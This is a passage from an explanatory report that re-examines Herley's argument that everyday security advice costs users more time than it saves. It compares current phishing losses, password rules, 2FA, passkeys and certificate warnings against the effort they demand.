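Phishing contributes little to the total. IC3 groups it with spoofing, in which the attacker pretends to be someone the victim trusts, and the two together drew 191,561 complaints, more than any other category. But they are not among IC3's ten costliest crimes, the tenth of which, card and cheque fraud, cost $282 million. Reported losses from phishing were therefore below $282 million, or less than $1,500 per complaint. Investment fraud cost $8.6 billion. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives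 72,984 complaints about it, so the average loss was nearly $118,000.

The FTC also collects fraud reports, and its total for investment scams in 2025 was $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Some victims may have reported to both agencies, but the similar totals suggest that what people report is fairly stable.

Losses that victims don't report are harder to judge. To report a crime, a victim has to notice it, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. Someone whose bank has already refunded her has little reason to write to the FBI, and a company may prefer to keep a breach quiet. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives a total about seven times IC3's, on the grounds that most of these crimes go unreported. Nobody can count unreported crimes, so a figure like this has to rest on a sample or an assumption,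 with the risks that Florêncio and Herley describe.

### The phishing sum with today's losses

Herley compared a minute a day spent reading web addresses with the time and money that users lose to phishing. The two cases below repeat his calculation with a low and a high estimate of current losses. Both keep his figures of 180 million users, $14.50 an hour and ten hours lost per victim. Keeping the first two figures favours the advice, because more Americans are online now and wages have risen.

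The low case uses only the 191,561 victims and $282 million in losses reported to IC3, although phishing must have accounted for less than the full $282 million. The high case multiplies those losses by 7.2 to match TechSpot's total and uses Gartner's victimisation rate of 3.2%, which Florêncio and Herley consider about ten times too high.

| | Herley's figures | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
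| Victimisation rate | 0.37% | 0.11% | 3.2% |
| Time lost per user | 2.2 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Money lost per user | $0.33 | $1.57 | $11.28 |
| The same money in working time | 1.4 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Total yearly loss per user | 3.6 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Cost of a minute a day, compared with the loss | 102 times | 51 times | 5.5 times |

Herley's conclusion holds in both cases. A minute a day of each user's time still costs more than phishing does, even if it prevents every attack, though in the high case the margin is much narrower than in 2009.

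The ten hours per victim is Herley's assumption. In the FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft, the median victim spent four hours on the problem, a tenth spent at least 55 hours, and a twentieth at least 130, so the average must have been at least 11 hours, close to Herley's figure. The Identity Theft Resource Center found a much higher average in 2009, 68 hours, among victims it had helped. With 68 hours per victim, the high case rises to 177 minutes a year, still less than half the time the advice takes.

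The conclusion would fail if reading addresses also prevented crimes that IC3 lists under other headings. Criminals took $3 billion in 2025 through business email compromise, in which they pose as a supplier or a boss and ask for a payment, and personal data breaches cost another $1.3 billion. With the same allowance for unreported crime, adding both to the high case raises the loss to about 13 hours per user. Reading addresses for a minute a day would then be worth the time if it prevented just under half of the loss. Some of these crimes begin with a password stolen on a fake login page, but an employee who pays a false invoice often hasn't visited a fake site, and her employer usually bears the loss.

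Less demanding advice now looks better than it did in 2009. Glancing at the bank's address for two seconds once a week takes 1.7 minutes a year. When losses include stolen money as well as lost time, this habit had to remove about half of a user's risk to be worthwhile on Herley's figures, but now has to remove only a quarter in the low case. On the same basis, an hour spent learning to recognise fake addresses equalled about 17 years of expected losses on Herley's figures. It now equals about eight years in the low case and eleven months in the high one.

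Advice against investment fraud could save far more than advice against phishing. Reported losses alone come to $48 per user, enough to justify more than three hours of precautions a year if they worked perfectly. Strong passwords and careful reading of web addresses do little to prevent this fraud, because the victims send the money themselves. Across all types of cybercrime, complainants aged 60 or over lost an average of $38,500 in 2025, compared with about $5,000 for those in their twenties.

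## Do people weigh costs against risks when they decide?

Spending a minute a day reading web addresses costs users more than phishing does, but this doesn't prove that users skip it for that reason. Herley inferred that people weigh costs against risks from their behavior. The advice costs more than it saves and most people reject it, so he reasoned that they must have noticed this at some level. But someone who rejects the advice out of habit, or who never reads the prompt, would behave the same way. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know the risk and cost of each choice, and participants need real money at stake.

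### A bank account with $5 in it

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) ran such an experiment in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* with 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker opened an account at a simulated bank and used it for five days. Some began with $5 and lost it if they failed to log in every day. Others began with $1 and earned another dollar for each daily login, up to $5. All the workers kept whatever was in their accounts at the end.

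Every evening, a program simulated hacking by emptying accounts chosen at random, and participants knew this. The sign-up page showed each participant a 1%, 20% or 50% risk of losing the money. It then offered two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a code sent to the user's phone as well as the password, and listed it as stopping 50% or 90% of attacks. Of the 150 workers, 125 finished the first round, and 107 of those finished a second round with newly assigned odds.

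Much as Herley would, Redmiles and colleagues judged whether each choice was rational by comparing the expected saving from 2FA with the value of the time it took. They valued an hour at $4.97, their estimate of the average wage on Mechanical Turk. At that rate, setting up 2FA cost 6.5 cents and each login 3.9 cents, so setup and five logins cost about 26 cents.

Take a participant with a 1% risk whose 2FA stops half of all attacks. It saves her, on average,

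0.01 × 0.5 × $5 = 2.5 cents.

She would spend 26 cents to save 2.5, so she should refuse. For a participant with a 50% risk whose 2FA stops 90% of attacks, the saving is

0.5 × 0.9 × $5 = $2.25,

and he comes out almost $2 ahead by accepting.

### Half the choices were right

In the first round 48% of participants made the better choice, and in the second 58% did. The share rose with the risk:

| Stated risk | Better choice | Right in first round | Right in second round |
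|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Refuse 2FA | 33% | 46% |
| Medium | Depends on the cost of 2FA | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | Accept 2FA | 63% | 75% |

Redmiles and colleagues describe their participants as frequently rational, but the results give little support for this. People who chose by tossing a coin would also be right about half the time, so the 48% is not evidence that participants weighed costs against risks. The 58% is weak evidence, because if 107 people tossed coins, the share who were right would be at least that far from half about one time in ten.

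At the lowest risk, 2FA always cost more than it was worth, so every participant who chose wrongly did so by accepting it. Two-thirds of the lowest-risk participants did this in the first round, and just over half in the second. This was unexpected, because security specialists usually complain that people protect themselves too little. Herley's account also predicts that people would refuse 2FA here, since its cost was about ten times its benefit. The setting may have made participants more willing than usual to accept it, though. A university's website offered them 2FA as they signed up, and they did not have years of uneventful logins behind them.

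The direction of the error is more certain than how often people over-protected themselves. If two-thirds of the lowest-risk group accepted 2FA, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than the highest-risk group's 63%. That is hard to reconcile with Redmiles and colleagues' finding, across all the first-round choices, that a higher stated risk made people more likely to accept.

The medium-risk results depend on assumptions about cost and risk. Redmiles and colleagues could not time people who had refused 2FA, so they assumed that using it would have cost these people twice the average, or about 52 cents. With a 20% risk and 2FA that stops half of attacks, the expected saving was 50 cents, so refusing was the better choice by two cents. At the average cost, accepting would have been better. They also counted the stated risk once for the whole game, although the program ran every evening.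 If participants faced a 20% risk on each of five evenings, the expected saving was about $1.31 and they should have accepted 2FA. At the lowest and highest risks, the better choice is the same whether the risk is counted once or every evening.

*Do Users Make Rational Security Decisions?*, a poster by the same researchers (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson), gives a higher figure. In the second round, 69% of the medium-risk participants who used 2FA had decided correctly, but this leaves out everyone who refused it.

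### Habit and stated risk

People's first-round choice predicted their second-round choice far better than the odds shown on the screen did. The odds of accepting 2FA in the second round were 83 times as high for people who had accepted it in the first round as for those who had refused, although the small sample makes this figure very uncertain (the plausible range is 21 to 326). By a rough statistical measure, the first choice accounted for 35% of the variation in the second. In the first round, when nobody had an earlier choice to repeat, the stated risk, the protection and the starting balance together accounted for 15% of the variation in choices.

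Redmiles and colleagues attribute the repetition to anchoring, the tendency to stick with one's first decision. But their data are equally consistent with people refusing both times because they dislike giving their phone number to an unfamiliar website. The 26 cents doesn't account for that dislike, so some of the refusals at high risk may have been more sensible than they look.

Participants responded to costs and risks to some extent. More accepted 2FA when it stopped 90% of attacks, and those whose ordinary logins had been slow in the first round were a little less likely to accept it in the second. Participants who began with $5 had 2.3 times the odds of accepting it as those who had to earn the money. Psychologists call this an endowment effect, in which people value what they already have more than what they could gain. Part of the difference may arise because someone who has earned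 only $2 so far has less to protect.

The paper concludes that people are boundedly rational, meaning that they consider some relevant facts and neglect others. One of its examples is unconvincing. People with weak passwords were no more likely than others to accept 2FA, and Redmiles and colleagues take this as a sign that users may not connect password strength with 2FA. But a random number decided who lost the money in this game, so a weak password did not raise the risk and participants were right to ignore it.

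Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users their odds. A bank customer does not know whether her yearly risk is 0.1% or 10%, and most everyday risks are smaller and harder to put a price on than the loss of $5. If people who were given the numbers did little better than chance, there is little reason to think that users weigh costs against risks correctly without them. Redmiles and colleagues would like websites to give each user an estimate of their risk and of the time a measure takes, but they concede that measuring the risk is an unsolved problem.

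### When paying more than the expected loss makes sense

The experiment's definition of rationality does not account for risk aversion, the caution that leads people to insure their homes. A participant who accepted 2FA when it cost slightly more than it was expected to save may simply have disliked the risk of going without it.

Risk aversion could easily change which choice was better at medium risk, where the saving and the assumed cost differed by two cents. It is a poor justification at the lowest risk, where participants would be spending 26 cents to lower their chance of a loss from 1% to 0.5%. For that to be worthwhile, they would have to mind losing $5 as much as other people mind losing $52. Few adults are that cautious about $5, though many reasonably would be about their savings, so an experiment with stakes this small can't show how people treat losses that would ruin them.

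### 2FA for everyone or for a few

Redmiles and colleagues also estimated what would happen if Mechanical Turk offered its workers 2FA. They took earnings and login habits from a survey, and assumed that workers withdraw their money once a week and that 2FA stops half of attacks. They also assumed that a quarter of workers have weak passwords and a 20% yearly risk of losing a week's earnings to a hacker, while the others have a 1% risk.

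If every worker used 2FA, it would cost $275 a week in time per 1,000 workers and save $148 in stolen earnings, a net loss of $126 after rounding. If only the workers who would gain from 2FA used it, it would cost $32 and save $128, a net gain of $96. On these assumptions, about one worker in nine would gain, namely those with weak passwords who earn more than a token amount on the site.

Both results need correcting. The calculation counts the cost of setting up 2FA every week, although each worker would set it up only once. With a single setup, 2FA for everyone loses about $64 a week, half the paper's figure. The $128 gain from selective use also appears to include savings for the lowest earners, who would not be using 2FA. Without those savings, the gain is about $84. The ranking of the two policies stays the same.

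The risks are invented, as Redmiles and colleagues stress, so the thresholds they calculate are more useful than the totals. A worker who keeps $741 in her account and logs in once a week benefits from 2FA if her yearly risk of being hacked is at least 1.5%. The threshold rises to 4.9% if she logs in every day, and to 68% for someone with $52 who logs in daily. All these thresholds would be lower if the calculation included the time victims spend clearing up after a hack.

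### Paying people to ignore advice

Another way to find out whether people weigh costs against risks is to pay them to take the risk and then change the price. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, did this with one of the oldest pieces of security advice, which is not to run unknown programs. In September 2010 they offered Mechanical Turk workers money to download a program and leave it running for an hour. They didn't explain what it did. Workers clicked through a consent form for a research study, but the project it named was fictitious and the download came from a privately registered website, so a criminal could have posted the same offer. The program was in fact harmless. The payment went up each week, and nobody could be paid twice:

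| Payment | Saw the offer | Ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

People were clearly more willing to download once the payment reached 50 cents. In a survey afterwards, the better-paid participants rated such downloads as more dangerous, at 2.9 on a five-point scale against 2.4 among those paid ten cents or less. Apparently the more worried workers didn't download until the payment made up for their worry, as people who weigh costs against risks would do.

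The fifth who ran the program for a cent are harder to explain this way. Suppose an infection takes ten hours to clear up, worth about $50 at the wage Redmiles and colleagues used. Running the program for $1 is then reasonable if the chance of infection is below 2%, but running it for one cent is reasonable only if the chance is below one in 5,000, and the workers had no grounds for such confidence. Christin and colleagues found that workers on online forums rated the task as legitimate because it paid on time and antivirus software had not flagged the program, neither of which proves that a program is safe. For half of the downloads, the program also asked for administrator access, which triggers a warning in newer versions of Windows, but the warning made no measurable difference.

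Christin and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the immediate reward and the contrast with the site's other jobs, since an hour of doing nothing is attractive compared with transcribing recordings. They also suspect that security software makes people take more risks, because 17.6% of participants who had it also had an infected computer, compared with 11.6% of those without it. That evidence is thin because they identified security software and malware only by name, and some of the apparent security software was probably malware.

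### Learning from experience and going along with the default

Real users mostly learn about risk from experience. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (2020), a set of experiments on security updates, participants repeatedly decided whether to install an update whose cost varied. Periods of free updates slowed their learning of the best policy. Many also behaved as though they meant to wait until updating was cheap and then forgot. These participants typically protected themselves too little, whereas the lowest-risk participants at the simulated bank protected themselves too much. One likely reason is that people who are told of a 1% risk focus on the loss, while people who learn from experience usually see nothing go wrong.

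*Moving Beyond Passwords* (Reittinger, Glas and Pernul, 2026) reports a field trial which suggests that many people decide without weighing costs against risks. The trial ran from February to July 2025 on a European website for booking medical appointments, and randomly assigned 3,680 users to different ways of being offered a passkey. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key on the user's device, typically unlocked with a fingerprint or a PIN. When new users saw the password and the passkey side by side, 18.5% set up a passkey. The share was 46.2% when the site highlighted the passkey button, and 55.4% when it opened the setup dialogue by default, leaving users free to cancel.

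All three groups faced the same risk and would have the same passkey afterwards. The default saved users little more than a click. Someone who had carefully compared a passkey with a password would not change her mind over a click unless she was almost indifferent, so careful comparison can't explain a threefold difference. The trial is a limited test of whether people accept protection that takes extra effort, because a passkey may be less trouble than a password in the long run. Reittinger also owns the website, and the analysis includes only users who agreed to take part and filled in a short survey.

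Across all versions of the site and all points at which it offered a passkey, between 32% and 59% of users who began the setup completed it, and the design made no significant difference to that share. The default worked mainly by bringing more people to the point of deciding, and close to half of them still declined.

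## Which advice on passwords and phishing has proved worth following?

Using a different password for each important account is better advice now than when Herley questioned it in 2009, because attackers now exploit reuse on a large scale. Rules requiring regular changes and special characters have fared worse, and under US government guidelines, websites should no longer impose them. Two-factor authentication (2FA) stops more kinds of attack than any password rule, but it takes far more of users' time on some sites than on others.

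### Changing passwords regularly

When organisations first made people change their passwords every month or so, attackers needed several months to crack one, so a change could come in time to stop them. Regular changes also limit how long an intruder can keep using a password, but they don't help if he does all his damage on the first day. Herley notes that they help only if the attacker waits weeks before using the password.

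Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether a new password shuts out someone who knows an old one. They had the hashed passwords of 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. Each account had between 4 and 15 successive passwords. The researchers cracked as many as they could and, for 7,752 accounts, recovered at least one password that the user had later replaced.

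Their program takes the old password and makes small changes to it, such as capitalising a letter, turning a 1 into a 2 or doubling an exclamation mark. It can combine up to three of 534 such changes, and it uses data from other people's accounts to choose which ones to try first. In an offline attack, it found a later password for 41% of the accounts, taking less than three seconds on average per password found. In an online attack, it got into 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten. People who had made a small change before tended to do so again, and the offline attack found a later password for 63% of their accounts.

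The 41% figure leaves out accounts where the researchers had no old password to start from. Even if the program had failed on all of those, it would still have found a later password for 31% of all accounts.

Regular changes did keep this attacker out of most accounts, especially when he had only a few guesses, but the benefit to the average user is tiny. On Herley's figures, phishing costs her 2.22 minutes a year. If one phisher in ten waits long enough for a change to matter, and the new password then keeps him out 82% of the time, the changes save her

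2.22 minutes × 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.18 minutes a year,

or 11 seconds. Nobody can invent and memorise four new passwords in 11 seconds.

Regular changes might also frustrate an attacker who is still guessing. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, took up the question of how large the advantage is. A simple case suggests that it is small. Suppose the attacker can try a quarter of all possible passwords every three months. If the password never changes, he is certain to find it within a year. If the user picks a new random password each quarter, he has a one-in-four chance each time, and the chance that he succeeds at least once is

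1 − (3/4)⁴ = 68%.

A slower attacker, who can try a tenth of the possibilities in a year, succeeds 10% of the time without the password changes and 9.6% of the time with them. Adding one random letter to the password would cut the attacker's chance to 0.4%, and the user would have to learn the longer password only once.

Official advice began to shift in 2015, when CESG, then the British government's adviser on information security, recommended against regular password changes. Its main reason was that the policy took no account of the inconvenience to users. Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016), in *Revisiting Password Rules*, reviewed research that also cast doubt on the rules against reusing passwords and writing them down.

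### Mixing letters, digits and symbols

Many sites require a mix of letters, digits and symbols to make passwords harder to guess. How much this helps depends on how many guesses the attacker gets. Suppose a site allows ten wrong guesses a day, so that an online attacker gets 3,650 a year. An offline attacker might manage a billion guesses a second. For passwords chosen at random, they would do as follows:

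| Password | Possibilities | Chance of guessing it online in a year | Time to try them all offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 1 million | 0.4% | A thousandth of a second |
| Eight lower-case letters | 209 billion | One in 57 million | 3.5 minutes |
| Eight characters of any kind | 6.6 quadrillion | Practically zero | 77 days |
| Fifteen lower-case letters | 1.7 × 10²¹ | Practically zero | 53,000 years |

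A password of eight random letters is 209,000 times as hard to guess as a six-digit PIN, but it makes the user very little safer. The PIN was already fairly safe against online guessing, and an offline attacker can guess the letters in less than four minutes. A password must be far stronger to defeat an offline attacker than an online one, and extra effort between those two levels adds almost no safety.

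Symbols and digits can take a password out of this range only if people choose them unpredictably. The University of North Carolina required at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. Zhang and colleagues still cracked 31,075 of the 51,141 passwords, or 61%, using only two computers. The university had hashed the passwords with a fast method, which made cracking easier, so another site's passwords might have been harder to crack.

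Herley mentions that Twitter was one of the few large sites without a limit on wrong guesses when an attacker guessed his way in. Even where a site has a limit, an attacker can make one guess at each of many accounts. If 48 million bank customers all had random six-digit PINs, one guess at each account would open about 48 of them. It would open many more if customers chose their own PINs, because some PINs are so popular. A site can prevent this by banning the most common passwords, which inconveniences only the people who try to use one.

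### What US guidelines now require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes rules for logging in to government services. The 2017 version said that sites "should not" require regular password changes or a mix of characters. After almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments, NIST replaced it with *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which changed "should not" to "shall not", turning the recommendation into a requirement.

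| Rule | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length when the password is the only proof | 8 characters | 15 characters |
| Minimum length when there is a second proof | 8 characters | 8 characters |
| Required mix of characters | Discouraged | Forbidden |
| Regular password changes | Discouraged | Forbidden |
| Change after evidence of a compromise | Required | Required |
| Check against a list of banned passwords | Required | Required |

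Enzoic, a security company, points out that password advice now emphasizes length instead of complexity. Sites should also accept spaces and set any maximum length at 64 characters or more, so a user can type a whole sentence. Rolling Thunder Security adds that NIST now formally accepts passkeys that users copy between their devices, though not at the highest of its three security levels.

The new rules reduce effort in some places but add it in others. Fifteen characters take longer to type than eight, especially on a phone. A sentence that is easy to remember is also a much weaker password than 15 random letters. A site can accept shorter passwords if it also asks for a second proof of identity, but that takes time too.

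Private companies don't have to follow NIST's guidance, although many of their policies refer to it. Some will keep the old rules, partly because, as Herley observes, whoever retires a piece of advice bears all the burden of doing so and gets none of the benefit.

### Using a different password for every account

In 2009 the typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so each password served about 3.9 sites. To stop reusing them, she would have had to remember 3.9 times as many. Having a different password for each site would make her safer only if an attacker got her password for one site, didn't already have her password for another, and knew her username at that second site. Herley could think of just two ways for this to happen. A phisher might fool her once, or a dishonest employee at one of the sites might steal her password. He called the reduction in risk minor.

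He did not count the theft of a site's entire password file. Dutson, Allen and colleagues note in *Don't punish all of us* that the number of data breaches has since risen rapidly. In an attack called credential stuffing, a program takes the usernames and passwords from one leak and tries them on other sites. Many sites use an email address as the username, so the attacker usually has the right username too. Neither a strong password nor a limit on wrong guesses protects someone who has reused a leaked password, because the attacker's first guess is correct.

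Suppose each site has a 1% chance of leaking its passwords in a given year. If a user has a separate password for her bank, the chance that a leak exposes it is 1%. If she uses the same password at 3.9 sites, the chance is 3.8%. If she uses it for all 80 of her accounts, the chance is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 55%.

Giving the bank its own password brings the 55% back to 1% and adds only one password for her to remember. Doing the same for a forum she rarely visits takes as much effort and protects almost nothing. Separate passwords are therefore well worth having for the bank and for the email account she can use to reset her other passwords. For most of the other 78 accounts, Herley's objection still holds if she has to memorise them all. The example exaggerates the danger when a leaking site has hashed its passwords well, because the attacker has to crack them first.

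She can also keep her passwords on a piece of paper in her wallet instead of memorising them. This takes almost no effort, and Herley points out that it exposes them only to someone who can get at the wallet, which an anonymous attacker in another country cannot do. The old rule against writing passwords down may therefore have done harm by discouraging the easiest way to have a different one for each account.

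A password manager does the same job and also types the passwords in. With a manager, using 80 random passwords takes little more effort than using one good password. But people get this benefit only if they let the program choose their passwords. About a quarter of respondents in the University of Southern California survey regularly did so. Many people apparently use the program to remember passwords they would have chosen anyway.

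### Adding a second proof

Two-factor authentication (2FA) protects people who reuse passwords or choose weak ones, because it asks for more than a password. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, by Golla, Ho and colleagues, cites Microsoft's claim that 2FA can prevent 99.9% of account hacks, and a study of professional hackers that found 2FA made breaking into accounts considerably harder. Microsoft sells login services, so its figure is not independent. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how likely a user is to be hacked in the first place.

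How well a second proof of identity protects an account depends on its type. A phisher can ask for a code on a fake page as easily as for a password, then immediately use both on the real site. Criminals can also take over a victim's phone number and receive the codes texted to it. Some services instead send a request that the user approves with a tap, but people who approve such requests every day may approve a criminal's by mistake.

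A security key, a small device that plugs into the computer, avoids the problem with fake pages because it responds only to the real site's address. Google began giving security keys to its staff in early 2017, and in mid-2018 it reported that no phishing attack on its more than 85,000 employees had succeeded since. There was no comparison group, but going that long without a successful attack would be surprising if the keys made little difference. The main drawback is the cost of buying a key for every user.

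Passkeys use the same principle on a phone or computer that the user already owns. Each site has a different passkey, which also prevents reuse. Where passkeys are the only way to log in, users don't need to read web addresses or memorise 80 passwords. If a site keeps the password as an alternative, an attacker can still steal it. The trial on the medical booking website showed that whether people set up a passkey depends heavily on how the site offers it.

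### What 2FA costs

Brigham Young University made 2FA compulsory in 2017, using the commercial service Duo. Dutson and colleagues surveyed 4,275 students, faculty and staff nearly a year later. About 56% found it easy to use and 55% felt safer with it. But 86% found it annoying, 69% said it added an inconvenient amount of time, and half would have preferred the university not to use it. Only 23% worried about someone breaking into their university account.

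Being locked out was the most serious problem. About 47% of respondents had been unable to get into their account at least once, for reasons such as a flat battery, a lost phone or no internet connection. Many could have avoided this if they had known that Duo's app can produce codes without a connection. Only about 11% of the university answered the survey, and annoyed people may have been more likely to respond.

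The time 2FA takes is easier to compare with the losses. An analysis of millions of logins at two other universities, cited by Golla and colleagues, found that 2FA took the average user tens of minutes a year, which it described as a small burden. But if 2FA took 20 minutes, that would be nearly three times the low estimate of current losses to phishing, which is 7.1 minutes per user a year. On the high estimate, 66 minutes, 2FA would have to prevent 30% of the losses to be worthwhile. These estimates cover phishing against all of a person's accounts, while the 20 minutes protect only one. On the other hand, they leave out credential stuffing and the university's own losses from a break-in.

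A site can save users time by asking for the second proof less often. Facebook asks for a code only when someone logs in from a device it doesn't recognise. If setting this up takes three minutes and the user rarely sees it again, preventing 42% of phishing losses in the first year would make up for the time spent, on the low estimate. After that, it takes users almost no time. At Brigham Young, users could set Duo to remember their device, but Dutson and colleagues thought the option should be more prominent.

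### Persuading people to use 2FA

Few people turn on 2FA when it is optional. Fewer than 1% of Dropbox users had done so by 2016, and fewer than 10% of Google users by 2018. Golla and colleagues tested different ways of asking American Facebook users without 2FA to turn it on.

In the first experiment, 697,212 people saw one of nine messages at the top of their Facebook news feed. A headline telling users they could increase their own protection against hacking raised the odds of a click on the "Turn On" button by 33%, compared with a neutral headline. A headline saying security was Facebook's responsibility made no significant difference. An explanation of how 2FA works raised the odds by 28%, but a promise that setting it up would take "just a few minutes" had no effect.

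In three further experiments on the message's design, adding the user's first name raised the click rate by 26%, covering the news feed until the user responded raised it by 22%, and adding a grey "Not Now" button raised it by 11%.

These increases start from a base of about 1%, the share of people who clicked on the neutral message. The best headline and the explanation together would raise that to less than 2%, and some people who clicked didn't finish setup. Better wording can add a lot of users on a site as large as Facebook, but the great majority still ignored the message.

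The setup-time result seems to count against Herley's view that people reject advice because it takes too much effort. Golla and colleagues suggest that "a few minutes" may have sounded too long to reassure anyone. But the explanation that worked also told users about the effort they would have to make for years, because it said Facebook would ask for a code only after a login from an unfamiliar device. The experiment can't show whether people responded to this or to the description of the protection.

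Of the Facebook users who turned on 2FA, 95.2% still had it on 90 days later, while half of the users at Brigham Young wanted to be rid of it. The Facebook users had chosen 2FA and rarely had to enter a code, so the two groups differed both in who used it and in how much effort it took.

### Being careful with email

The usual advice against phishing is to be careful with email, but specialists don't agree on what this means. In 2014, researchers at Google asked 231 people with at least five years' experience in computer security for the three most important pieces of advice they would give someone who knew little about technology. Eleven said never to click links in email, and nine said not to click links from unknown senders. Four said to be suspicious even of messages from people you know, and eight said to examine each link before clicking.

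Someone who never clicked on a link would have trouble confirming a new account or resetting a password. She could examine every link instead, but if she gets 20 messages with links a day and spends two seconds on each, that takes four hours a year. This is well over three times the loss from phishing, even on the high estimate. Checking only messages that ask for a password or a payment would take a small fraction of that time and cover most of the danger.

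Training in spotting fake messages has to meet the same test. If it takes ten minutes a year, it costs users more than phishing does on the low estimate, even if nobody who takes it is ever fooled again. On the high estimate, it has to remove 15% of the risk to be worthwhile. An employer may find it worthwhile even if it removes less, because one deceived employee can cost the company far more than she loses herself.

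### Too much advice to rank

The 231 experts gave 152 different pieces of advice. The most common were to keep software up to date (90 experts), use unique passwords (68), use strong passwords (58) and use 2FA (36). Only three recommended frequent password changes. Five recommended writing passwords down, and at least one advised against it.

Even the most popular advice, which was about updates, came from only 39% of the experts. Each expert was asked for just three pieces of advice, so the other 61% may also have valued updates. Nobody asked the experts to compare one piece of advice with another, so the counts aren't a ranking. Most of the 152 pieces of advice were sensible individually, but together they gave users little idea where to start. The US government's list of security tips, which had 51 entries when Herley complained about it, had by then grown to 57 pages with 534 recommendations.

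The Google researchers suggested keeping the list of advice short and considering how often people have to act on it. People need to turn on automatic updates only once, but the advice to think before clicking applies dozens of times a day, and the researchers would give such advice only if it is highly effective. By that standard, automatic updates belong near the top of the list, but only 19 of the 231 experts mentioned them, the same number that told people to think before they click.

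## Why did people ignore certificate warnings, and what changed that?

A browser shows a certificate warning when it cannot verify a website's identity. Nearly all of these warnings have been false alarms, and for years most people clicked past them. Chrome users continued to the site after 70% of warnings in 2013, but after only 39% by January 2015. Google achieved the drop mainly with a new layout that made turning back the obvious choice, though users understood the new warning hardly any better than the old one.

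### What sets off a warning

A certificate links a website's name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs it, and every browser comes with a list of authorities to trust. When someone opens an encrypted page, the browser checks that the signature leads back to an authority on the list, that the certificate is in date and that it covers the site's name. If a check fails, someone may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have made a mistake.

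Two studies counted how often each check fails. Akhawe, Amann and colleagues (2013), in *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?*, spent nine months monitoring the encrypted web traffic of about 300,000 users on ten research, university and government networks. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted warnings in the browsers of people who had agreed to share usage data.

| Reason for the error | Faulty connections on the ten networks | Warnings in Chrome |
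|---|---|---|
| No trusted authority signed the certificate | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| Certificate is for another name | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Certificate has expired | 7.7% | 17.6% |
| Other | – | 1.4% |

Expired certificates are the most familiar mistake, but they cause fewer than a fifth of the errors. Far more often, the browser doesn't recognise the certificate's issuer, or the site's owner signed the certificate themselves. According to Akhawe and colleagues, one reason is that owners expect a certificate from a trusted authority to be expensive. Name errors can be trivial. For example, a certificate for bank.com does not cover www.bank.com. Some sites also fail to send one of the signatures that link them to a trusted authority. A browser that stored the missing signature during an earlier visit to another site can use it, so two people may open the same site and only one sees a warning.

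*Improving SSL warnings*, Felt's talk about her work on Chrome's security team, lists causes of certificate warnings that have nothing to do with the website. (SSL is an older name for the encryption that websites use.) If a laptop's clock is two years slow, a valid certificate appears to start in the future. A hotel's Wi-Fi may intercept the first page a guest opens and show its own login screen instead. Some antivirus programs, schools and employers decrypt traffic to inspect it, and replace the site's certificate with their own. If they set this up badly, the user gets warnings on one site after another.

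### How often a warning is real

On the ten networks, 1.54% of 3.9 billion connections had an error that would raise a warning. Akhawe and colleagues ask what this means for a user if attackers intercept one connection in a million. A million connections then produce

1,000,000 × 0.0154 = 15,400 false alarms

and one real warning. Suppose the victim of an interception loses ten hours clearing up, as in Herley's example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year, and that turning back always prevents the attack. Obeying a warning then saves the user, on average,

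36,000 seconds ÷ 15,401 = 2.3 seconds.

Anyone who needs the page loses more by giving it up than they save, on average, by obeying the warning. If websites and browsers cut harmless errors to one in 500 connections, about one warning in 2,000 would be real, and obeying a warning would save an average of 18 seconds.

The attack rate in this calculation is an example, because nobody has measured it. The 1.54% also overstates how often warnings interrupt people. It implies about 22 errors per user per month, but Felt, Ainslie and colleagues reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) that most Chrome users saw one warning a month or fewer. A page can open many connections for its text, images and scripts, and an error in one of them may not stop the page from loading. If only one harmless error in 22 interrupts the user but every attack does, about one warning in 700 is real, and obeying a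 warning saves 51 seconds on average.

These are averages over all websites, and the chance that a warning signals a real attack varies widely between sites. Banks and large email providers seldom get their certificates wrong, so a warning on a bank's site is more likely to be real than one on a hobbyist's forum. An attack is also more harmful at a bank. A user who obeys warnings on her bank's site and ignores the rest may do better than one who treats them all alike.

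### Had a warning ever saved anyone?

In 2009, Herley estimated that practically 100% of certificate warnings were false alarms. He could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

Herley argued that attackers had little reason to trigger a warning. A phishing site doesn't need encryption, and almost none of the sites on PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, used it. The few that had certificates had valid ones. An attacker intercepting a connection could often avoid the warning too. A user who types "paypal.com" or clicks on a search result may start on an unencrypted connection, and an attacker who has tampered with the router can then send her to a copy of the site with a valid certificate for its own, slightly different address. Herley listed six ways of getting to PayPal, and only two protected the user from this: typing the full address, including "https://",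 and using a bookmark that contained it.

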